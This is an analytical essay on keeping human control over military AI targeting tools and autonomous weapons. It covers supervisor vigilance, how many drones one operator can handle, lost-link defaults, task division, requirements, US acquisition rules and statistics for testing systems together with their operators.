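Both crews noticed that an engagement was under way, but supervisors on a long watch can miss even that. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre after the Patriot shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The board's figures imply that Patriot crews rarely had an enemy missile to react to. Sixty units were on duty for 30 days, a total of 1,800 unit-days, and there were nine enemy missiles, or one for every 200 unit-days.

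People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens, and they detect less the longer they watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, which concerns how rare the errors are. Hawley writes that sustained watching is mentally tiring and that long periods without a fault make people complacent, so they skip checks. They also lose track of the situation, so when an alarm comes, they spend the seconds reserved for diagnosis working out what has been happening before they can judge it. Over months, they get less practice at controlling the system themselves.

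Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone monitoring an automated system to stay highly vigilant for long periods. He bases this view on long experience and other people's research, but gives no rate at which attention falls, so a programme cannot use it to decide whether a watch should last 30 minutes or four hours. Testers could measure the decline by inserting simulated false tracks at different points in a shift and recording how often the crew stop the system from engaging them. Simulators also help crews practise, although Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which a supervisor is most needed are the hardest to train for.

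### How many machines one person can supervise

If one quiet machine leaves a supervisor bored, a manager may be tempted to assign several. The usual estimate of how many comes from robotics and is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The formula is:

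fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds, one supervisor can handle at most seven machines. Each machine takes 20 seconds out of every 140, or a seventh of the supervisor's attention, so seven machines take all of it.

That leaves the supervisor no spare time. The formula also assumes that the machines need help one at a time, whereas real ones may need it at the same moment. If the same machines need attention at random intervals, a standard queueing calculation gives about a 40% chance that a machine has to wait when one person supervises four, and over 70% with seven. A surveillance drone can circle until the supervisor is free, but a weapon due to fire in 20 seconds will go unsupervised if it has to wait that long.

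Measured performance tends to fall below what the formula predicts. Olsen and Goodrich expected this, because a person with more robots has more to remember, which lengthens each interaction. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in experiments by Olsen and Wood, users directing simulated robots in a search plateaued at about eight robots, though the plateau depends heavily on the task. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimated how many robots people managed.

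Their explanation is that neglect time combines how long the robot can perform acceptably alone with how long the supervisor thinks it can. If a drone can perform acceptably alone for 120 seconds but a wary operator checks it every 60, the simple formula says the operator can supervise four drones instead of seven. An overconfident operator who leaves each drone for 200 seconds appears able to handle 11, but each drone then spends 80 seconds performing unacceptably. Better autonomy therefore increases the number of drones an operator can supervise only if the operator learns how far to rely on it.

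One person has nevertheless commanded a much larger group. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two trained commanders who took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and small drones at a US Army urban training site in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders such as to survey a building, and software chose the vehicles to carry them out. The commanders completed their missions, and an algorithm classed them as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 workload estimates.

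This is consistent with a fan-out of seven, because the commander mostly directed groups, and seven groups of 15 would make 105 vehicles. But the experiment measured workload and mission completion, not whether the commander could spot one vehicle about to do something wrong and stop it. Identification was also easy for the robots, because printed tags stood in for enemies and civilians. In three later experiments on team size, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that controlling machines in groups allows larger teams but makes it harder to observe and direct each machine. A programme that uses armed drones needs to know how many a supervisor can stop individually, which may be far fewer than the supervisor can send on a mission.

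### Watching the system instead of each shot

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro argues that last-second overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. He gives the example of a white van that may be carrying explosives. If the cues a soldier would use to judge it are systematic, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model, a stressed person with seconds to decide may do no better. Santoro proposes instead that commanders decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Operators would then monitor the system as a whole and step in if they saw signs that it was going wrong, such as engagements drifting from the expected pattern.

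People have time to do what the proposal requires, because a drift lasts for hours or days while a single engagement lasts seconds. However, the proposal has no test data yet, and it needs many events to work. Suppose a system normally errs in 5% of engagements and a fault doubles that to 10%. A supervisor who raises the alarm at ten errors in 100 engagements would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time, but would miss the fault 45% of the time. After those 100 engagements, the faulty system would also have made roughly ten wrong engagements, and somebody would need to have recognised them as wrong.

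The image tool makes 600 nominations a day, which is enough data to reveal a pattern. A sudden rise in nominations from one district would stand out by the afternoon. Patriot fired too rarely in 2003 for anyone to find a pattern in its engagements, but it observed tens of thousands of friendly flights. Counting how often the software briefly labelled one of them a missile could have revealed the problem before anyone fired. According to Hawley, there were already anecdotal reports of such close calls in the 1991 Gulf War.

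Santoro's case against individual overrides applies to an operator who knows no more than the system does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have known more if the battery's communications equipment had arrived. On the day of the Vincennes shootdown, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship. Removing the individual veto would lose a useful check when a supervisor has separate information and the time to use it. If the supervisor has neither, it is more honest to describe the job as drift monitoring.

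### When the link fails

A supervisor can stop a distant machine only while a signal reaches it. In the swarm exercise, vehicles needed a clear line of sight to a base station and periodically lost contact, even though no enemy was jamming them. Olsen and Goodrich point out that communication delays affect a machine much as neglect does, and the same applies to a lost link. A drone with a neglect time of two minutes can lose contact for one minute without much harm, but not for ten.

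Designers and commanders therefore have to choose beforehand what the machine does when it hears nothing. Boardman and McNeish list preset responses to particular situations, and criteria for aborting or disabling the system, among the ways to keep control without live supervision. They add that people setting these must consider the moral and legal contingencies in advance. The options for an armed drone whose operator has already accepted a vehicle as a target might look like this:

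| Behaviour when contact is lost | What it preserves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the accepted target | The mission | A bus pulls up beside the vehicle and nobody can call off the strike |
| Circle and wait for contact | The chance to resume | The drone runs low on power or the enemy shoots it down |
| Return to base with weapons locked | People near the target | The target escapes, and the drone may cross friendly air defences unannounced |
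| Land or disable itself | People elsewhere | The enemy recovers the drone, or it comes down on someone |

No single response to a lost link is safe in every situation. A missile defence gun that stops firing when its link fails could leave a ship's crew to die, while a drone that keeps attacking over a town could kill civilians. One way to choose is to estimate how long the last human decision stays valid. Suppose commanders judge a wrongful strike 50 times as bad as losing the target, and the chance that civilians have arrived grows by one percentage point for each minute without contact. Continuing is better only while that chance is below about 2%, so the drone should break off after two minutes. Near a busy market, the limit might be a few seconds.

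An enemy who learns what a system does by default when it loses contact can exploit that behaviour. If drones return to base, a cheap jammer can defend the target. If they attack anyway, jamming turns a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. The default also has to cover cases where the link works but the supervisor is absent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew left their system running automatically while they took cover, and it misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy and targeted it, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A system that switched to standby when its crew left would not have targeted the F-16, but it would have left the battery undefended against the attack they were sheltering from.

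## Setting limits and human roles during design

People have to make many decisions while designing a military AI system, including what a drone does when its link fails, which tasks the operator keeps, where the system may work, what the screen shows and what the system records. If nobody assigns these decisions, engineers will make them in passing as they write the software.

### Dividing the work between person and machine

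Human factors specialists call the division of tasks function allocation. They list every step of the job, then decide whether a person, the machine or both should do it. Boardman and McNeish treat this as the foundation of human involvement in a system. It belongs to a wider practice called human systems integration, which means designing staffing, training and safety together with the equipment. The Pentagon's instruction on that practice dates from April 2022, according to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*

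For the image tool, a sensible division might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search the images | Tool | Operators cannot look at every square kilometre |
| Check the protected-site list and the age of the site's file | Tool, which shows the operator both results | The same rule applies everywhere |
| Identify the vehicle | Both, with the operator going first in snow | Which of them is more accurate depends on conditions |
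| Judge who is nearby | Operator | The answer depends on context outside the crop |
| Decide whether to strike | Commander | The commander has the authority and the legal duty |

In the invented timings used earlier, the operator's five basic checks take 140 seconds, half of which goes on two database searches. If the software runs both searches and the operator spends ten seconds reading the results, the review takes 80 seconds. The risk is that an operator who sees only a green tick will miss that a file is six years old, which they might have noticed if they had opened it, so the screen should show the file's date.

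A worse approach is to automate whatever is easy and leave the rest to the operator. If the tool accepted all the clear cases by itself, the operator would see only doubtful ones and might gradually lose a sense of what an ordinary military truck looks like.

Each update can shift the division of tasks, so programmes need to revisit it. Boardman and McNeish want programmes to treat the loss of human involvement as a separate risk and to reassess that risk regularly, using reviews of the task division and usability test results.

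### Limits that the software can enforce

Software can enforce some of a commander's judgement as operating limits. Besides time and area, the Department of Defense directive mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A drone can check the time and its position with a clock and a satellite signal. Checking for snow is harder because it requires a weather feed or a snow detector, which will make mistakes. A rule against striking near civilians is even harder to enforce, since a satellite image may not show who is inside a building.

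Designers also have to choose between a warning and a block. Before the Minab strike, officials reportedly ignored repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. A block would have held the target until somebody updated the file, but blocks take staff time. If 15% of the image tool's 600 daily nominations relied on old files and each took ten minutes to re-verify, the work would fill 15 of the unit's 24 operator-hours. Commanders would soon demand a way round the block. A programme could apply the block only to buildings, use warnings for vehicles on open roads, and name the one officer who may lift the block.

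An enemy who gains access to the software could move a boundary or delete a school from the protected list. The directive therefore requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures in proportion to the harm such interference could cause.

### What the screen shows and what the system records

The cadets at West Point had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. A designer could do the same in the image tool by hiding its label until the operator has made a first judgement. At ten seconds per judgement, this would take 100 minutes a day for 600 nominations, or 7% of the operators' time. Hiding the label on a random tenth of nominations would take ten minutes a day, and would also show how often operators disagree with the tool when they haven't seen its label.

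Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that staff should be able to reject an output without disrupting the rest of the work, and to see which model, version, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases would go automatically to a more senior reviewer. Their design is conceptual and they report no trial of it. Even so, it would let the image tool's operator pass a doubtful bus to someone with more time, instead of having to accept or reject it.

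Wei and Shu would also log the model version, the rules it triggered, human interventions and the outcome. These records cover the machine fairly well, but to understand the operator's part in a mistaken strike, investigators would also need to know which images the operator opened and how long each stayed on the screen. Operators may resent such close monitoring, and some may open extra images only to leave a good record. To get honest data, a programme should say in advance who can see the logs and whether supervisors may use them for discipline.

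### One requirement, from wording to figures

Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for accepting the product. The NATO team's "[sufficient time]" does not yet meet that standard. The time has to cover understanding the situation and the system's state, predicting what the system will do, deciding and acting.

An analyst would begin with how long each task takes. Suppose that, after the new division of work, a typical case takes 90 seconds: 80 to review the nomination and ten to record the decision. Many cases take longer. Say a trial with trained operators shows that nine in ten reviews finish within 150 seconds. The programme then adopts 150 seconds as its figure.

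At 150 seconds per nomination, three operators cannot keep up with the tool. If each takes a ten-minute break every hour, together they have 72,000 seconds of working time in an eight-hour shift, which is enough for 480 nominations, but the tool makes 600. The manager has to pay for a fourth operator, ask for a higher confidence threshold, or have the software hold back the surplus.

Enough time is still no guarantee of good decisions, so the specification also needs a result. Suppose commanders will tolerate 25 wrong nominations passing review in every 1,000, and the redesigned tool gets 60 wrong. Operators then have to catch 35 of the 60, or 58%, which the programme rounds up to 60%. To be 95% confident that the true catch rate is above 60%, testers need to see operators catch at least 69 of 100 planted errors. The finished specification might read:

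- The software gives an operator at least 150 seconds for each nomination and holds back any surplus.
- Only the watch commander can shorten that time, and the system logs the reason.
- In each permitted climate, trained operators catch at least 69 of 100 planted errors and reject no more than 10% of valid nominations.
- A new model version or a new region cancels the result until testers repeat the trial.

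The limit on rejecting valid nominations stops a unit from passing by rejecting nearly everything. People still chose the figures of 25 and 150, and may have chosen badly, but a tester can now fail the system if it doesn't meet them.

### Two frameworks for the whole lifecycle

A good specification can still fail if nobody trains the operators or reads the incident reports. Boardman and McNeish describe a NATO lifecycle framework that sets out when each kind of work should happen. It starts with law, policy, doctrine and organisational culture, then moves through design, testing, training and mission planning to the mission itself. The unit then holds a debrief to consider how people used the system as well as whether it worked. If the debrief finds problems, the programme returns to design or testing.

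Verdiesen and colleagues sort controls into three layers and three periods instead. The governance layer consists of law, policy and command. The socio-technical layer covers how people and machines work together, and the technical layer covers the system itself. Boardman and McNeish filled in the grid with examples, some of which appear here:

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
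|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review, national AI policy | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluating the policy, sharing information with the public |
| Socio-technical | Training, task division | Operating procedures, recording who is responsible | Incident analysis, reviewing the training |
| Technical | Requirements, tests, checks on training data | Limits for each mission, monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Retraining on collected data |

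The NATO framework helps a manager with timing, and the grid makes omissions easier to spot. A programme that relies on laboratory tests and an operator's approval fills only two of the grid's nine boxes. Neither framework shows how much to spend on each box or which control to keep when money runs short.

There is no public account of a real programme trying either the NATO framework or the grid from Verdiesen and colleagues. The framework draws on the practices of participating countries, but Boardman and McNeish report no trial and say specific methods still need significant work. Verdiesen and colleagues originally developed their grid for autonomous weapons. Its published applications include a conceptual study of surveillance drones and a simulation involving an airborne autonomous weapon.

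Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the systems combined. An analyst might approve the image tool's nominations while another officer approves the flight plans that a second program builds from them. If the second program sends the drone an hour late, neither officer has a reason to look at the road again.

### Santoro's case for control at the design stage

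In his Modern War Institute article, Santoro goes further than either framework and argues that the main control over a high-stakes system belongs in its design. In his example of the white van that may be carrying explosives, he thinks a model could use cues such as odd timing, closeness to known threats, and behaviour that breaks with local habits.

Any rule for acting on those cues will miss some dangerous vans and flag some harmless ones, and Santoro wants leaders to decide beforehand how to balance these errors. Say one white van in 200 carries explosives, and a rule flags 90% of the dangerous vans and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 200 vans, it will flag about 11, and at most one of those is dangerous. That might justify stopping and searching all 11, but hardly firing on them. A commander can work this out far more reliably in advance than a frightened soldier can at a roadblock.

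Santoro considers his proposal compatible with Directive 3000.09, but writes that in practice armed forces have defaulted to an override at the point of action, "where the argument for it is weakest".

*Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), a Breaking Defense article by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, adds a reason to intervene early. By the time a person has to decide whether to approve a strike, the software's earlier choices about positioning forces and ranking targets may have left them few options. Annett and Giordano propose translating the commander's intent into a weighting function, W(f), where f is how quickly something changes. Applying W(f) to the system's own activity, A(f), gives its actual behaviour, S(f). The weights preserve slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose and policy limits, and strengthen or weaken fast reactions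 according to context.

The article offers no test of this model. Someone also still has the difficult task of foreseeing that a school bus pulling up beside a target should outweigh nearly everything else. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, a companion text on the same model, still requires a human in the loop at some steps.

### Ramos's case for judgement in the moment

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a different conclusion from a mistake of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon that had been in a firefight for twenty hours in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and both his snipers and machine-gun team reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire. They shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

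Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome if it had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter. In a city street, a crouching child could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer intent from behaviour and social cues. He believes software can only match patterns and that more data or computing power will not turn this into judgement.

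Ramos's story also supports Santoro's argument, because a trained leader with good support still chose wrongly. Heller (2023) similarly objects that critics of autonomous weapons assume soldiers perceive accurately and understand rationally. Ramos clearly does not assume that, but he does not compare how often soldiers and machines misjudge the same scenes, and his claim about what AI can never do is much harder to establish than a claim about present systems. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues instead that the machine takes over a role people had understood to depend on human judgement, and that this change needs scrutiny however the machine works.

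Ramos has firmer support in the law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the rule of proportionality.

Engineers cannot assign a fixed value to the military advantage of a strike in advance, because it depends on the circumstances. Destroying a truck on a bridge may offer a large advantage while the enemy is retreating across the bridge, and none once a ceasefire begins. On this view of the law, a commander has to assess each attack individually. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues more generally that humanitarian law presupposes a capacity for judgement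 that current AI systems lack.

The commander need not make that assessment in the last few seconds. An officer who releases a drone over an empty stretch of road for 20 minutes can assess the attack before launch, provided that the limits hold and the situation does not change much. An engineer who sets a threshold two years earlier has no particular attack to assess, so Santoro's approach can cap the risk that a system may take but can't replace the commander's assessment. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the department to define appropriate judgement for the whole engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon.

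*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ban would in effect be an operating limit that governments set for every programme, and commanders would no longer decide some cases themselves. A weapon that targets white vans would be a hard case for the ban's wording, because vans usually have people in them.

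### When the situation is new

Santoro considers the objection that combat is too varied for any training data to cover. He replies that a stressed person may do no better than the model, and adds that rules chosen beforehand matter most in new situations.

That holds for the roadblock, where soldiers can follow a rule to stop every doubtful van at a distance. But a person can also realise that they don't understand what they are seeing, and then wait or ask. Engineers can program a system to hold fire when it detects an unfamiliar scene, but this safeguard will sometimes fail because the system assigns high confidence to a scene unlike anything in its training data.

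An unfamiliar situation can also make a whole fleet of machines fail at once if they share a model. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared models erode the variety of thinking that helps people notice what those models miss. Suppose each of 100 soldiers independently has a 20% chance of misreading a new decoy. About 20 will misread it, and the others can warn them. If 100 drones share a model that has a 20% chance of misreading the decoy, the average number of mistakes is also 20, but there is a 20% chance that all 100 drones misread it together.

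ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that advocates a legal minimum of human involvement, argues that the spread of modern machine learning into more varied settings is a more urgent problem than autonomy itself. A missile defence gun on the open sea seldom encounters a new kind of object, while the image tool may encounter several whenever its unit moves. This difference supports Ramos's distinction between uncluttered and cluttered environments. It also adds to the design work, because someone has to define "uncluttered" as an operating limit and decide what the weapon does when it reaches that limit.

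Controls set during design therefore work best in new situations when holding fire is safe. Ramos's platoon could not safely hold fire. In such cases, a person's judgement is most useful when they can see or ask about something the system cannot, but Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners shared the same mistaken belief about where the enemy was.

### Who answers for a bad design

After the wrong location came under fire, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. When control is exercised during design, it is harder for any one person to say this. For example, a drone might strike a bus in the snow after an engineer lowered the threshold in March, a manager dropped the winter trials in June to save money, and a commander who knew about neither used the tool in January. Each may have acted reasonably on the information they had.

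Santoro argues that everyone in the chain is accountable, though to different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to people who design, buy and test AI. An engineer who followed established protocols would face different consequences from one who ignored a known fault.

This is fairer than blaming an operator for a fault they could not see. But it depends on records that connect the strike to the threshold and the cancelled trials. Military law also covers only some of the people involved. An engineer at a software company is not normally subject to it, so the department would have to rely on contract terms and civilian courts. Chateigner expects responsibility to diffuse among designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes named accountability roles to prevent this. For the image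 tool, one officer could sign for the threshold and another for the decision to omit winter trials.

Older weapons show how accountability suffers when human judgement ends early. Bell (2025) finds recurring problems with accountability and with protecting civilians in unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and "signature" drone strikes. Soldiers make all their decisions about a landmine when they lay it, and years later nobody may know who laid it. Signature strikes targeted people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, which is worryingly similar to using a rule that flags white vans.

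In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) considers legal compliance too narrow a test and would ask whether current choices lead to a more violent future. Neither side of the argument about timing answers that question. A force could document every threshold, have a commander assess every attack, and still strike more often because finding targets has become easy.

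### Why the US software pathway scored "Partial"

The paperwork a programme must produce partly determines whether anyone signs for a threshold. In the United States, a programme like the image tool's would normally follow the Software Acquisition Pathway, which has a planning phase followed by an execution phase of repeated small releases. Lugo and Davis examined whether the pathway's rules and related guidance give a programme office enough direction on AI. They used policy scenario analysis, which applies the rules to an imaginary programme to find weaknesses before they affect a real one.

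Their imaginary programme, Targeting AI, combines optical images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. It has to run near the front, where communications are poor. For comparison, they applied the same steps to a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. In both cases, they coded how well the guidance supported five concerns in the planning phase.

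| Code | Meaning | Result for Targeting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Direct mandate, assigned role, decision trigger or specific content | Testing |
| Partial | Relevant guidance without enough detail to apply it consistently | Data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after fielding, human oversight |
| Absent | No meaningful guidance at that point | None |

Human oversight scored "Partial". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a 2021 memorandum and a 2022 strategy address matters such as accountability and limits on use, but the pathway does not turn them into a required plan or a standard decision criterion. A programme can therefore enter the execution phase before anyone has verified that an operator will be able to override the system. The flight planner had no comparable problem, because its logic is transparent and planners can check a route against known fuel, weight and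 weather data.

Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI track within the pathway, beside the existing ones for applications and embedded software. Its planning documents and reviews would have to cover human oversight. Programmes would also have to describe where their training data came from and how they labelled it, and state what triggers retraining, a return to an earlier version or a new authorisation. Reviewers of the image tool could then ask, before development starts, for its task division, its 150-second specification and the name of whoever is responsible for the threshold.

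One analyst did all the coding because only one of the two authors had direct experience of defence acquisition. The study therefore has no measure of whether a second person would agree. The distinction between "Explicit" and "Partial" is also narrow. Testing was rated "Explicit" only because of supplementary guidance that a busy programme office might not find.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the flight planner differs from Targeting AI in its stakes as well as its technology, so some of the contrast may come from targeting rather than AI. Comparing Targeting AI with a conventional, rule-based targeting program would have separated the two effects. Both programmes are also imaginary and the analysis stops at planning, so it can identify a missing review but cannot show that any operator has lost control as a result. Some real offices may make up for the missing review through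 their own good practice.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Lugo and Davis used documents as they stood in November 2025, and the Pentagon has since added to them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, requires measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability. Defence organisations must verify these benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. This gives programmes firmer direction on upkeep, but the instruction's section on AI adds no review of human oversight and refers designers back to the same pathway.

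Most of that section concerns AI that helps write software. The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be held to account if things go badly. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. All AI-generated code, including automated tests, must go through the same checks as handwritten code or similar ones. Before the code enters the codebase, reviewers must check it for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, and intellectual property or licence problems.

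The instruction requires a human reviewer only for critical changes, so organisations could apparently let software review the rest. It therefore matters a lot who decides which changes are critical. In the image tool, changes to the confidence threshold and the boundaries of protected zones are plainly critical. The order of nominations in the queue also affects which ones an operator reaches at the end of a shift, even though it looks cosmetic.

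The Pentagon's software website, code.mil, notes that generative AI turns developers "from creators to reviewers". They then face much the same problem as the operator. A developer who can carefully read 300 lines an hour needs 20 hours for 6,000 lines of AI-generated code. The instruction requires training on the flaws common in such code, but doesn't set a reading time or the share of flaws reviewers should catch. Reviewers should also be wary when one model has written both the code and its tests, since the tests may miss the same problems the model missed in the code.

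Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* describes a draft instruction, apparently an earlier version of this one, that called this record an AI bill of materials. If engineers discover that a coding model mishandles map coordinates, they could use these records to find the military tools it helped to write.

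## Testing the system together with its operators

Testers need to run a trial to find out whether a system meets a specification such as the image tool's, with 150 seconds per nomination and 69 planted errors out of 100. They usually begin with the model alone, then add the rest of the equipment, the operators and an opponent. Lawyers review the evidence before the system is fielded, and monitoring continues for as long as it is in use.

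### From stored images to the field

The earliest tests use images that engineers held back from training. A computer can score 10,000 of them overnight, so testers can easily compare the system's performance in summer and winter, or on buses and troop carriers. The scores are only as accurate as the labels, and they don't cover any kind of scene that nobody photographed.

Held-back images also become less reliable as a test with repeated use, because an engineer who sees a score, adjusts the model and tries again gradually fits the model to the test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon test office's rules for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, deals with this by dividing the data into four sets. Engineers train the model on one set and tune it on another. They share a third set with the testers so that both can check the same results. The testers keep the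 fourth set to themselves. It shares no items with the others and includes conditions missing from the training data, which for the image tool would mean snow, camouflage netting and some corrupted images.

Testers then try the model inside the complete system. Engineers often compress a model to fit the computers a unit has in the field, which can change the model's answers. Two programs may also interpret map references differently, so that a correct detection appears 50 metres from its true position, next door to a clinic. Scripted tests can find such faults, but they can't show whether an operator under pressure will read the date on an old intelligence file.

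A trial with operators takes a long time mainly because errors must be as rare as they will be in service. If 6% of nominations are wrong, operators have to review about 1,670 of them to see 100 errors. At 480 a day, that takes three and a half days for each climate. Testers could finish in a morning by making half the nominations wrong, but the result would overstate the unit's performance because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Operators who know they are being watched may also check more carefully than they would on a night shift.

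Operational tests add realistic conditions and, ideally, an opposing team that can change its tactics between runs. Suppose the image tool errs in 6% of nominations on the first day. The opposing team then discovers that netting makes a bus look like a troop carrier, and by the fourth day the error rate is 20%. A four-day average would not describe any of the conditions a unit will face later, so testers should report the final rate and how fast it rose.

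Test ranges have few realistic opponents. According to *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the annual report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), ranges need more movable mock-ups of enemy air defence vehicles, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that an enemy would use. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. Rival states also develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated simulations of them. Operational tests are therefore limited to the enemies that testers can imitate, and a unit may face a different one in combat.

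Lawyers use all this evidence when they review weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but its own directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Reviewers can find that a weapon cannot be aimed at a specific target, or that it is lawful only in open country. They cannot approve future attacks, so commanders still have to assess each one. It is debatable whether software that only nominates targets is a "means or method of warfare", so the image tool's manager might have to request a review that nobody has demanded.

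Monitoring after fielding is the only source of evidence about real combat, but a unit often never learns whether the vehicle it struck was a bus. The number of rejections is the easiest figure to track, but it can be misleading. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and operators catch 60% of them, or 36. If snow then raises the number of wrong nominations to 120 and tired operators catch only 30%, they still correctly reject 36, but the number of wrong nominations that pass review rises from 24 to 84. Planted errors would reveal the drop in the catch rate, and an audit of randomly chosen accepted nominations would reveal the extra mistakes.

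### How many clean trials are enough

For some errors, such as nominating a marked ambulance, testers hope to see no failures at all. But a short run without failures proves little. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure rate with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is where:

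(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. That gives the earlier figures of 300 clean trials for a rate below 1% and 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a tool that makes 600 nominations a day could produce about four such failures a week.

If one trial fails, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300, and if two fail, they need about 630. Good systems also fail this test quite often, since one with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. A manager will then want to try again, which is reasonable once but dangerous as a habit. Testers need to record every attempt, because if engineers submit 20 versions that each fail in exactly 1% of cases, and each version gets 300 fresh trials, there is a 63% chance that at least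 one completes them without a failure.

It is harder to make trials independent than to run many of them. Suppose testers have 3,000 images, 300 from each of ten flights. Images from one flight share the same light, terrain and often the same vehicles. If m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between their results, the effective number of trials is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 97 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

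The bound also applies only to conditions like those that testers sampled. If 300 trials passed without a failure, but 270 took place in the desert and only 30 in snow, the failure rate in snow could still be 10%. Such differences can be large, as Maven's accuracy reportedly halved in bad weather. Covering every condition would take many more trials. Four seasons, five sensors and three kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, so testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 trials.

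Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense recommends in its manual, searches for faults with fewer tests. Testers can cover every pair of conditions, such as snow with radar or radar with forest, using 20 of the 60 combinations. This should expose a fault that two conditions cause together, but not one that needs all three. It also gives no failure rate for the 40 untested combinations.

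An update weakens the evidence further. Retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere, so strictly the count of clean trials returns to zero. Testers can rerun their withheld images on the new version, and if it gives the same answers, the old results still provide some evidence. Equal scores are not enough, because two versions may both err in 6% of cases while the old one misreads buses and the new one misreads ambulances. Operators used to the old version will then be checking for misread buses.

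The main obstacle to retesting is finding 3,000 fresh, correctly labelled cases from enough separate places, especially if the programme wants a new model within 30 days of release. Operator time is a smaller obstacle, because three operators can review 3,000 nominations in just over six working days.

### The operator as part of the system

Boardman advises testers to treat the user as part of the system, because a unit fields the tool and the operator together and the errors that reach a commander depend on both. Even if each does well in separate tests, they may do poorly together, since operators may miss the same mistakes that the tool makes. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, similarly cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations.

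Unlike a model, which engineers can copy exactly, operators differ from one another, tire and move to other posts. If three operators catch 50%, 70% and 90% of errors, their average of 70% might pass the image tool's trial, but a unit staffed with people like the weakest operator would miss half the errors. Testers can reduce this problem by recruiting more operators, including recent trainees, and by reporting the spread of catch rates as well as the average.

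Skilled operators may also compensate for poor software, allowing it to pass a test. A programme can prevent this by setting a minimum standard for the software alone as well as for the software and operators together. Operators can be treated as components of the system for measurement, but unlike other components they have legal duties, and testing them with the software doesn't settle who should answer for a mistaken strike.

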